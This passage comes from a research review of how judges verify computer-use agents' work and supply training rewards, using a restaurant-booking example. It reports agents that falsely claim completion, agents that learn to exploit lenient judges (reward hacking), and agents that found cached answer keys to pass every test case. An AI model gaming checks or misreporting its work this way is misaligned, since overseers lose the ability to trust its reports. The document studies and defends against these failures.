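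The opposite error, failing to stop, was also common. In 26 of the 40 applications, the software didn't check whether the agent was making progress. One agent opened a drop-down menu and took a screenshot, which closed the menu, so it repeated these steps indefinitely.

These counts show how widespread the faults are among applications, but not how often users encounter them, because Shao and colleagues searched for known faults instead of sampling ordinary runs.

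### Agents that collect proof

In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) train agents to prove that they have finished. The agent ends its run by submitting a message and a list of step numbers. Each number refers to one action and the screen that followed it, so the evidence comes from the record of the run, not from the agent's description. A separate judge sees only this evidence and is instructed to assume that anything not shown did not happen.

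If the record contains no good proof that the task is complete, the agent can take further steps to get some. For example, when a user installs a browser extension, the confirmation dialog disappears after the last click, but that doesn't show that the installation worked. An agent trained this way can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submit that view as proof.

The training rewards honest evidence as well as success. The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if it proves that the task failed, and another 0.8 if the judge finds the task complete. The table shows success rates on AndroidLab, a phone benchmark with 138 test tasks:

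| Model | Before training | Trained on standard examples | Trained on examples that include evidence | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5% | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 22% | 29% | 35% |

The gains are large, but it's unclear how much collecting evidence contributed, because the examples with evidence also contained new responses from two larger models, which may have been better teachers. A language model scored the final results, and Cai and colleagues don't report how often the trained agents wrongly claimed success. The agents also read a text description of each phone screen, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can judge their work from images.

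Letting the agent choose the evidence can also hide mistakes the agent didn't notice. An agent that overlooked the ticked box for Lucia's paid dining club would have no reason to submit the screenshot that shows it.

### Sending the agent back to work

An outside judge can also check the agent's work before the run ends. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in macOS applications and had three agents attempt them. When an agent stopped, a vision-language model used the instruction and the final screenshot to judge whether the task was complete. If not, the agent received the model's reasons and tried once more from where it had stopped.

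The five judge models, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed with human labels on only 52% to 73% of runs, but their feedback raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms, for example from 40% to about 51%. The weakest agents gained most. The experiment had no comparison group in which agents tried again without being told what was wrong, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

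*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter stopping rule. The agent first turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen at the end. When it judges that they all hold, a separate model call rereads the instruction and must find direct visual evidence for each condition, including confirmation of actions such as saving or sending.

In one run, the user wanted a presentation's slide numbers in red. The agent changed one slide template and declared the task done, but the check showed that the number was still grey and the file unsaved. The agent searched for instructions, found a second template and changed that too. When it again declared the task done, the check rejected the claim because the file was still unsaved. The check accepted the result after the agent saved the file.

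The check had a modest effect on 361 OSWorld tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced false claims of completion from 105 to 91 and raised the success rate from 68.8% to 71.7%. Of the tasks that still failed, 91.9% ended in a false claim of completion, compared with 95.5% without the check. The same model did the work and judged it, so the agent and the judge probably made many of the same mistakes. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 steps, the check lowered the success rate from 66.0% to 63.1%, possibly because rejected claims used up steps.

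Rejecting correct work can also do harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) falsely told agents built on 14 models that their work was faulty. On average, the agents were worse at defending work they had just completed than earlier work, even though they had just verified the recent work.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for whether checking and correcting helps. It describes a single step, but it works equally well for one check at the end of a run. Let $p$ be the chance that the work is right, $c$ the share of errors the check catches, $r$ the share of those that the agent repairs, $f$ the share of correct work that the check rejects, and $b$ the chance that an unnecessary correction spoils it. The check helps if

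$$(1-p)\,c\,r > p\,f\,b$$

Suppose the check catches 75% of errors, the agent repairs half of those, and the check rejects 30% of correct work. For $b$, the share of wrong rejections that turn a success into a failure, Andrade and colleagues' web test gives a rough figure of 11%. An agent that is right 80% of the time then gains 7.5 percentage points from repairs and loses 2.6 from wrong rejections. An agent that is right 95% of the time gains 1.9 points and loses 3.1, so the same check lowers its success rate.

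### A stopping rule for the booking at Lucia's

These results suggest a stopping rule, although nobody has tested this exact combination. If a user wants a table for two at Lucia's on Friday at 7 pm, the agent writes down before acting that, at the end, a reservation with those details must exist and the user must not have joined or bought anything else. It also checks that the slot is free. Kumar and colleagues' system similarly checked whether a task was possible before changing anything, and refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks without refusing any possible ones.

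The agent fills in the form and clicks "Complete reservation". The site returns to its home page without a message. The click may have worked, so the agent waits for the page to settle and opens the user's list of reservations, which is better evidence than the home page. What it does next depends on what it finds:

| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A table for two on Friday at 7 pm | Stops, and gives the user the confirmation number |
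| A table for two on Saturday at 7 pm | Changes that booking to Friday, then opens the list again |
| No reservation | Waits, reloads the list and looks for a confirmation email, then submits once more only if it finds neither |
| A list that it can't open, and no email | Doesn't submit again, but tells the user what happened and asks them to check |
| The right table, plus a dining club membership | Tells the user and asks whether to cancel the membership |

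The number of retries should depend on what a repeated action could do. Opening a calendar twice is harmless, so the agent can follow Han and colleagues' limits, trying another method if the same action has no visible effect twice and changing the whole approach if the same screen comes up three times. Submitting a booking form again could create a second booking, so the agent should retry only once. If that fails, it should report the problem, because an agent that has failed twice to fix something has probably misunderstood it.

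The agent should also ask the user what to do if 7 pm is full, if the site requires a payment the user never mentioned, or if it meets a login page or CAPTCHA. Agents rarely stop in such cases on their own. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) gave agents instructions that contradicted themselves or the screen, and on average they responded correctly less than 10% of the time. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, the WebVoyager agent met a CAPTCHA and kept clicking until it ran out of steps.

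Putting the limits in the program that runs the agent is therefore safer than relying on the agent to notice trouble. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that watches for signs such as repeated screens and unusually long output. When set to interrupt at most 10% of successful runs, it caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. It missed every failure in the media-player and document tasks, where the agent usually made a quick mistake and confidently declared success, so it can't replace a check at the end.

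The response to an alarm also matters. When the system stopped at each alarm, its success rate fell from 80% to 72%, because some of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. When a stronger model instead corrected the agent after an alarm, 23 of 70 failed tasks succeeded on a second attempt. At Lucia's, the agent could respond to an alarm by showing the user the half-finished form and asking how to continue, which would keep the work already done.

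## Using verdicts as training rewards

The last section described using a judge's verdict to send an agent back to finish one booking. Training the agent on such verdicts changes how it handles every later booking. This takes tens of thousands of verdicts, mostly on tasks that have no checking script, so a cheap model judge is very attractive. But the agent learns from wrong verdicts as readily as from correct ones.

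### Imitating accepted runs or rewarding them

The simplest method is to collect many runs, keep those that the judge accepts and train the agent to imitate them. Researchers call this filtered behaviour cloning. If $R_i$ is 1 when the judge accepts run $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_i R_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)}\big)$$

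Here $\pi_\theta(a_t^{(i)})$ is the probability that the model, seeing the same screen again, repeats the action from step $t$ of run $i$. Rejected runs drop out of the sum. In *WebGym* (2026), the agent makes new attempts as it improves, and each update trains it to imitate only the successful ones. This raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B from 26.2% to 42.9% on the test tasks.

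Reinforcement learning can also use the rejected runs. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. The judge gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. For attempt $i$, the result is the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

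4. An update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The method limits how far one update can move the model.

An attempt's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the other rewards in the group. If the judge accepts every attempt or rejects every attempt, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing about that task.

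In the basic version, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the sensible clicks in a failed run. Hu and colleagues consider this a serious problem for computer-use agents, because a run can have 50 to 200 steps and only one reward, at the end.

Most teams start with some imitation, because an agent that never succeeds gives the judge nothing to reward. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains small models on live websites, first has the model imitate a small set of runs collected with a stronger one. With imitation alone, one wrong click can take the agent to a screen that no example covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Hu and colleagues cite a result that, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the harm over $H$ steps can grow in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. An agent that practises on its own trains on the screens its mistakes lead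 to.

### DigiRL, WebRL and ZeroGUI

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, compared the two methods on phone tasks from Android in the Wild. Their small agent, with 1.3 billion parameters, succeeded on 17.7% of tasks after training on human demonstrations. It then learned from recorded runs and finally from its own attempts, on up to 64 phone emulators at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each attempt, using a version of Pan and colleagues' judge with some human-labelled runs as examples. Bai and colleagues report that the judge's average error was 2.8% against human judgement.

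They also trained a second model to estimate $V(s)$, roughly the agent's chance of success from screen $s$. For any step $h$ before the last, the credit for the action is

$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h}\, r + (1 - \lambda^{H-h}\, r)\,\big(V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)\big)$$

where $r$ is the judge's final verdict, $H$ is the length of the run and $\lambda$ is a weight, typically a little below 1. If the judge rejected the run, $r$ is 0 and the credit is just the change in the estimated chance of success. If it accepted the run, the last few actions get a credit close to 1 almost regardless of that estimate. The agent imitates every action whose credit is above $1/H$.

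A good action in a failed run can therefore still become a training example, which filtering whole runs would not allow. But if the judge wrongly accepts a failed run, most of the run's late actions also become examples to imitate. This would be rare with a judge as accurate as Bai and colleagues report. Their agent reached 67.2%, compared with 57.8% for filtered behaviour cloning.

They also found that a copy of the agent frozen in early June 2024 got worse over the following days as websites and apps changed, while a copy that kept training held its level. This shows why it is useful for a judge not to need a script for each task.

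WebRL, a training system for web agents from the same year, also created new practice tasks. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), WebRL generates them from the agent's earlier runs. Nobody has written a checker for these new tasks, so a system like this needs another source of rewards.

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, removed people from the process almost entirely. A vision-language model looks at a random starting screen and writes tasks for it, some of them deliberately impossible so that the agent learns to answer "FAIL". A vision-language model also judges the runs, with three safeguards against accepting failures:

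- It sees every screenshot, because some results show only as a change between two screens.
- It doesn't see the agent's responses, which may falsely claim success.
- It reads each run several times, and the agent gets a reward only if most of the verdicts are "success" or, in the stricter version, all of them are.

After training on the invented tasks, the agent trains on the benchmark's own test tasks, still with rewards from the judge. On OSWorld, the method raised the success rates of two agents, UI-TARS and Aguvis, by 14% and 63% in relative terms. These scores came from OSWorld's scripts, not from the judge that supplied the training rewards. But a score obtained after training on the test tasks measures how well the agent adapts to tasks it has already met, and the agent may do less well on new ones.

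### What each kind of mistake teaches the agent

As argued in the first section, false positives do more harm in training. The table illustrates how much, using an agent that attempts a task 16 times and truly succeeds twice. It shows what four judges would reward on average. The Universal Verifier's error rates come from CUAVerifierBench, and those of WebRL's judge come from Shi and colleagues' desktop test, which that judge wasn't designed for.

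| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Chance that it rejects both successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from the first section | 25% | 5% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.3% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house runs | 1% | 32% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Universal Verifier, outside runs | 8% | 31% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 10% |
| WebRL's judge, desktop runs | 0% | 99% | 0.01 | 0 | 99% |

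With the judge from the first section, nearly two-thirds of the rewards go to failed runs. The Universal Verifier misses about a third of the successful runs, but on the in-house runs about nine in ten of its rewards go to successes. On the outside runs, slightly more than half do, despite a false positive rate of only 8%.

Lenient and strict judges also have unequal effects on a GRPO update. If a perfect judge rewards the two successes, each gets an advantage of +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If the lenient judge rewards both successes and four failures, all six get +1.3, so the push towards the right behaviour is halved and the four failures are reinforced just as strongly. If a strict judge rewards only one success, that one gets +3.9. The success it missed gets −0.3, the same as the 14 failures, so it is slightly discouraged.

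Yang and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that false positives hurt training more than false negatives. They suggest this is because an agent can learn fairly precisely what to do from a reward, but little about what to do instead when the reward is missing.

By the same arithmetic, the asymmetry should reverse once the agent succeeds most of the time. If the judge accepts 14 of 16 attempts, each of the two it rejects gets an advantage of −2.6. If one of those two was actually a success, training would push the agent strongly away from correct behaviour. So a judge that suits a weak agent may be too strict for a strong one. Filtered behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it discards rejected runs instead of training against them.

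Even a very low false positive rate can be a problem early in training or on difficult tasks, because most runs fail. If the agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, the Universal Verifier's rates on the in-house runs would give about 42% of the rewards to failures. In 1,000 attempts, it would reward 1% of the 980 failures, or about 10 runs, and 68% of the 20 successes, or about 14 runs.

Training on a vision-language model's verdicts can fail badly, as robot experiments show. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model as the only source of rewards. The model often marked the task as successful too early, for instance when the robot had only picked the object up. Across five training runs, the reward rose steadily, but the robot never completed the task.

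A verdict can also be correct about the final state but wrong about which agent caused it. *WEBSERV* points out that agents in an earlier system, WebAgent-R1, could use the same web server at once and interfere with each other. If one agent cancels a booking that another has just made, the agent that made the booking loses its reward because of the other's action.

### When a strict judge leaves nothing to learn from

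A training judge can be too strict, as the last row of the table shows. WebRL's judge never rewarded a failure, but about 99 in 100 groups of attempts like the one in the example would earn no reward from it, so the agent would have almost nothing to learn from.

A judge with this problem can still have high accuracy. Sun and colleagues describe about 90% accuracy as a common working threshold for a judge used in training. In the example, a judge that rejected all 16 attempts would be 87.5% accurate, close to that threshold, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

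Gumbsch and colleagues ran into this when they tried to fix their robot's judge. Before training began, they had a second model rewrite the judge's instructions over and over, and kept whichever version scored highest on a few human demonstrations. The score was

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

The tiny weight on successes reflects how much the researchers feared false positives. But a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 on this scale, against 1.01 for a perfect judge. The Universal Verifier's in-house rates would score only about 0.997, so the formula would rank this useful judge below one that rejects everything. The search did sometimes get stuck on instructions that rejected everything, so the researchers repeated it up to ten times, with different starting points and different models doing the rewriting, and chose the best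 result. Giving successes more weight would have fixed the problem more directly, but it might have let in more false positives.

A group can have no accepted attempts even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the agent fails all 16 times, a perfect yes-or-no judge rewards none of the attempts, including one that was a click away from the goal. A reward with more than two levels could distinguish that attempt from the others.

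### SeekJudge's graded reward

Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge partly for this. Its reward for run $i$ combines a score for the whole run with the average score of the run's steps:

$$R_i = T_i + w\,\bar{s}_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the run score, the single number that SeekJudge's statistical model produces, $\bar{s}_i$ is the average step score and $w$ is a weight. The judge also puts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score:

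| Class of step | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes a subgoal | +0.15 |
| Picks the right option where the choice takes knowledge of the program | +0.10 |
| Undoes an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Ordinary step on the right path | 0 |
| Detour, repeated action with no purpose, or ignored warning | −0.05 |
| Wrong action that affects the result | −0.15 |
| Claims completion of an unfinished task | −0.15 |

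(The fifth row covers three of the classes.) The weight $w$ is 2, which the team set once and never tuned.

In an invented example, two attempts at the booking at Lucia's take ten steps each. The first completes the booking and two subgoals, with a run score of 0.80. Its step scores add up to 0.30, an average of 0.03, so its reward is 0.80 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.86. The second stops one page early and claims success. It completes one subgoal, takes one detour and makes one false claim, with a run score of 0.35. Its step scores add up to −0.05, an average of −0.005, so its reward is 0.35 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.34. A yes-or-no judge that wrongly accepted the second attempt would have given both a 1.

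The step scores can change the reward by at most 0.3 in either direction, and in practice they change it much less. The penalty for falsely claiming success in a 15-step run, the longest the team allowed in training, is only 0.02. The agent therefore has to learn from the run score that unfinished work isn't rewarded.

### A controlled comparison of rewards

To test whether this works, Wan and colleagues trained agents on OSWorld tasks with four different rewards, keeping everything else the same. The rewards came from OSWorld's scripts, SeekJudge, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, a judge made up of several agents. The researchers trained two models, each separately on tasks in the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. OSWorld's scripts then measured success on tasks the agents had not trained on. The table shows averages over the three kinds of task.

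| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, test success | Qwen3-VL-8B, test success |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Across the six combinations of model and task type, agents trained on SeekJudge's reward scored an average of 3.3 points higher than agents trained on the scripts, with a standard error of 1.15. This is surprising because the scripts also did the final scoring. Agents trained on the scripts did better on the tasks they had practised (with Qwen3-VL-8B, 56% against 49%) but worse on new ones.

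A graded reward might explain this, but the team's test of the idea supports it only weakly. With UI-TARS on the Impress tasks, training on the scripts' reward led to a test success rate of 30.4%. Training on a plain yes or no from SeekJudge led to 35.9%, on its graded run score without the step scores to 33.6%, and on the full formula to 38.8%. The yes-or-no reward beat the scripts, and the graded run score alone did no better than the yes-or-no reward. Repeated training runs differ by about two points, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret.

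Giving each step its own reward, instead of adding the average to the run's total, didn't reliably help either. It changed test success by between −10 and +10 points, depending on the model and the type of task.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 3.3-point difference. Each type of task had only 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks, so 3.3 points is less than one test task for any single type. The standard error comes from three pairs of repeated runs and covers the randomness of training but not the choice of tasks. SeekJudge was behind the scripts in one of the six comparisons and less than a point ahead in another. The team was also testing its own method, and the two rival judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, with no adjustment for these tasks.

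SeekJudge did get such an adjustment. Wan and colleagues fitted the statistical model behind the run score on about 1,000 runs labelled by OSWorld's scripts, so the reward that beat the scripts was partly based on their labels. In one of the six comparisons, they used a version fitted on other data. Test success was 36.5%, still well above the 30.4% achieved with the scripts, so the adjustment evidently wasn't essential there.

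The safest conclusion is that, on a small set of desktop tasks, a good judge's rewards can train an agent about as well as handwritten scripts. Shi and colleagues found much the same with the Interactive Reward Agent, which checks files and settings before it gives a reward. They trained three agents and measured success on OSWorld:

| Training tasks | Source of the reward | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
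| OSWorld tasks | OSWorld's scripts | 34.9% |
| OSWorld tasks | Interactive Reward Agent | 34.0% |
| Tasks written by a model | Interactive Reward Agent | 33.5% |

The first two differ by about three tasks out of 369, so they are practically tied. The last row is the most useful because those tasks had no scripts, and the agent still came within 1.4 points. However, the comparison lists only trained agents, so it shows that the rewards are similar but not how much any of them improved the agent. The scores would also be close if none of the three agents had learned much.

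These rewards came from the Qwen3.6 version of the judge, which was wrong on 15% of the recorded runs, so a judge can apparently make a fair number of mistakes and still be useful in training.

### Measuring reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an agent learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. If the judge accepts a certain kind of failure as success, training rewards attempts that fail that way and makes them more common, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

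To measure this, Wan and colleagues checked every training run of the Qwen3-VL-8B agents twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's scripts, which played no part in the training. They tracked both pass rates over the 75 training updates and averaged them over the three types of task. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the scripts' pass rate | Judge's rate minus scripts' rate, at the start | The same, at the end |
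|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

Agents trained on CUAJudge's verdicts improved by 30 points according to those verdicts, but the scripts did not confirm 25 of those points. With SeekJudge, the unconfirmed part was 4.2 points, and the agents improved at the tasks about twice as much as with CUAJudge.

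CUAJudge also went from stricter than the scripts to far more lenient during training. At the start it passed fewer runs than they did, so a test on the untrained agents would have made it look rather strict. Nobody altered the judge, but the trained agents' runs contained more of what it accepts.

OS-Themis remained strict throughout and showed little reward hacking, but agents trained on its verdicts improved no more than those trained on CUAJudge's. It is probably another judge that rejects too many successful runs for agents to learn much from it.

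Some of the unconfirmed points may not be reward hacking, because scripts reject some good runs. In the blind re-check of 71 disputed runs, people agreed with the model judge on 48 and with the script on 23. But the gap was about a sixth as large for agents trained on SeekJudge's rewards and checked by the same scripts, so faulty scripts can't explain most of CUAJudge's 25-point gap.

Wan and colleagues report only the pass rates, not what the agents learned to do. The errors that judges generally make suggest likely habits, such as stopping early on a screen that looks finished or ending with a confident claim. Someone would have to read runs from late in training to check.

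### Making the judge harder to exploit

**Stricter voting.** ZeroGUI's unanimous vote works very well if the judge's mistakes are unrelated. With three readings, the lenient judge from the table would then accept only 1.6% of failures and reject 14% of successes. In the 16-attempt example, it would reward 1.7 successes and 0.2 failures. But a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and in *trajectory-judge*, about three-quarters of the majority vote's misses were unanimous. If the same share of the lenient judge's wrong acceptances recurred every time, a unanimous vote would still reward about 2.6 failures instead of 3.5. These would be the judge's consistent mistakes, which are the easiest for an agent to learn to exploit.

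Leaving out the agent's responses, as ZeroGUI does, directly addresses one consistent mistake. But the judge then can't check tasks that ask for an answer, and Sun and colleagues found that removing the reasoning and action text lowered accuracy considerably.

**Updating the judge on new runs.** CUAJudge's drift is a good reason to retrain or re-prompt the judge as the agent changes. Wan et al. and Gumbsch et al. each adjusted their judge only once, before training. GRPO compares attempts only within a group, so changing the judge between updates shouldn't disrupt training much.

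The new labels have to come from a source other than the judge, because training the judge on its own labels would only make it more confident in its mistakes. Gumbsch and colleagues get labels with little extra work by cutting off each human demonstration at every possible point, which turns one successful run into many that are known to be unfinished. A developer could do the same with successful bookings at Lucia's, ending each run just before the last click and adding a false claim of success. These runs would resemble the failures that judges most often accept, but they would not include new tricks that the agent discovers during training.

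Wrong labels can also cause damage. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions to raise a score. In one case, the rewriting model deleted correct legal-compliance rules to match a wrong label. Wahi also rewrote a judge's rubric in six rounds, but the gains levelled off. Only requiring the judge to give its output in a fixed order helped reliably.

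**Programmatic checks on a sample.** Wan and colleagues' measurement can also be used to detect drift. If some of the training tasks have scripts, a developer can run them on the same attempts and track the gap between the two pass rates. With 100 checked runs, and a judge and script that disagree on a quarter of them, the gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. A sample of that size would be enough to detect CUAJudge's drift of 25 points but not SeekJudge's 4 points, which even 1,000 runs would barely detect.

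A script can also withhold rewards, not just monitor them. Under Wahi's rule, a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, never the reverse. For a computer-use agent, a short script might check that the exported file exists or that the agent pressed the final button, and withhold the reward if not. A partial check like this is much easier to write than a full one, but it must test something that every successful run does. If a form can also be submitted with the Enter key, for example, requiring a button press would wrongly reject some successful runs.

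Wahi also planted cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score would be a sign of cheating. ZeroGUI's impossible tasks could serve the same purpose. If the judge rewards an agent for booking a table at Lucia's on a day when the restaurant is closed, the judge is certainly wrong, and no script or human reader is needed to find the error.

### The cost of training-scale judging

Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of judging what they call a modest training run, which has 200 updates, each using 16 tasks with 16 attempts per task, for a total of 200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts. At the May 2026 list prices, these would cost about \$4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about \$68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. (Based on their prices for judging the benchmark, Opus would cost closer to \$4,300 to \$5,000.) A project usually needs many such runs.

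The expensive judge makes fewer mistakes, but the difference is perhaps smaller than its price would lead one to expect. The table applies each judge's error rates on the full OSReward benchmark to 51,200 attempts by an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, so 5,120 of them are real successes.

| Judge | Cost | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about \$4,000 | 4,660 | 5,110 |
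| GPT-5.5 | about \$2,300 | 4,700 | 5,620 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | about \$68 | 4,430 | 6,450 |

Even with the best judge, slightly more than half of the rewards would go to failures. Spending some of the \$4,000 on scripts for some of the tasks, or on people to label runs from late in the training, may well help more than paying for the most accurate judge on every attempt. Starting with easier tasks would also help, because a higher success rate increases the share of rewards that go to successes with any judge.

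Judges that examine each run more closely use more computation. At its average token use with Qwen3.6, the Interactive Reward Agent would need roughly 7 billion tokens to judge 51,200 runs.

Judging also takes time, and expensive hardware may sit idle during the wait. SeekJudge shortens the wait by summarising each step as soon as it happens, while the computer is still carrying out the agent's next action. In Wan and colleagues' test, the delay outside the agent's own work fell from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, and the whole round was about a sixth shorter.

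### Scoring an agent that the judge has trained

If a developer trains an agent with a judge, that judge's pass rate is no longer independent evidence of how good the agent is. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the agents' pass rates rose by 30 points when measured by CUAJudge but by 5 when measured by the scripts.

Correcting the score for the judge's error rates, as in the section on benchmark scores, can make it less accurate if those rates were measured before training. CUAJudge passed too few runs at first, so a correction based on the untrained agents would have raised its scores. By the end of training, its uncorrected scores were already almost 18 points too high.

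Using a different model judge for the final score helps only partly, because strong judges tend to accept the same failed runs. An agent that has learned to satisfy one strong judge has probably learned to satisfy others to some extent.

Scripts have the same problem when they supply the rewards. Wan and colleagues measure the gap between judge and script, which is zero by definition for agents trained on scripts, so it can't show whether those agents learned to exploit a flaw in the scripts. SeekJudge's statistical model also learned from the OSWorld scripts that later measured its agents' success, although the version without this overlap did nearly as well.

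A separate evaluation needs:

- **Tasks the agent hasn't practised.** Wan and colleagues held some back for this purpose. They also averaged the results over several points in training, which avoids reporting only the most flattering one.
- **A different source of truth.** This can be people, or scripts that played no part in the rewards. For results that no screenshot shows, the people also need access to the files or accounts.
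- **Labels on the trained agent's own runs.** If the developer still wants to use the judge for part of the scoring, its error rates have to come from runs that the agent made after training.
- **A fixed set of test cases that nobody uses to make decisions during training.** Wahi's system gives a warning when the score on the training cases rises and the score on the held-out cases doesn't.
- **No access to the answers.** In one of Wahi's systems, agents found cached answer keys in their environment and passed 100% of the cases, although their true rate was 68%. A computer-use agent can open any file on its machine, so the checking scripts, reference answers and judge's instructions should all be somewhere else.
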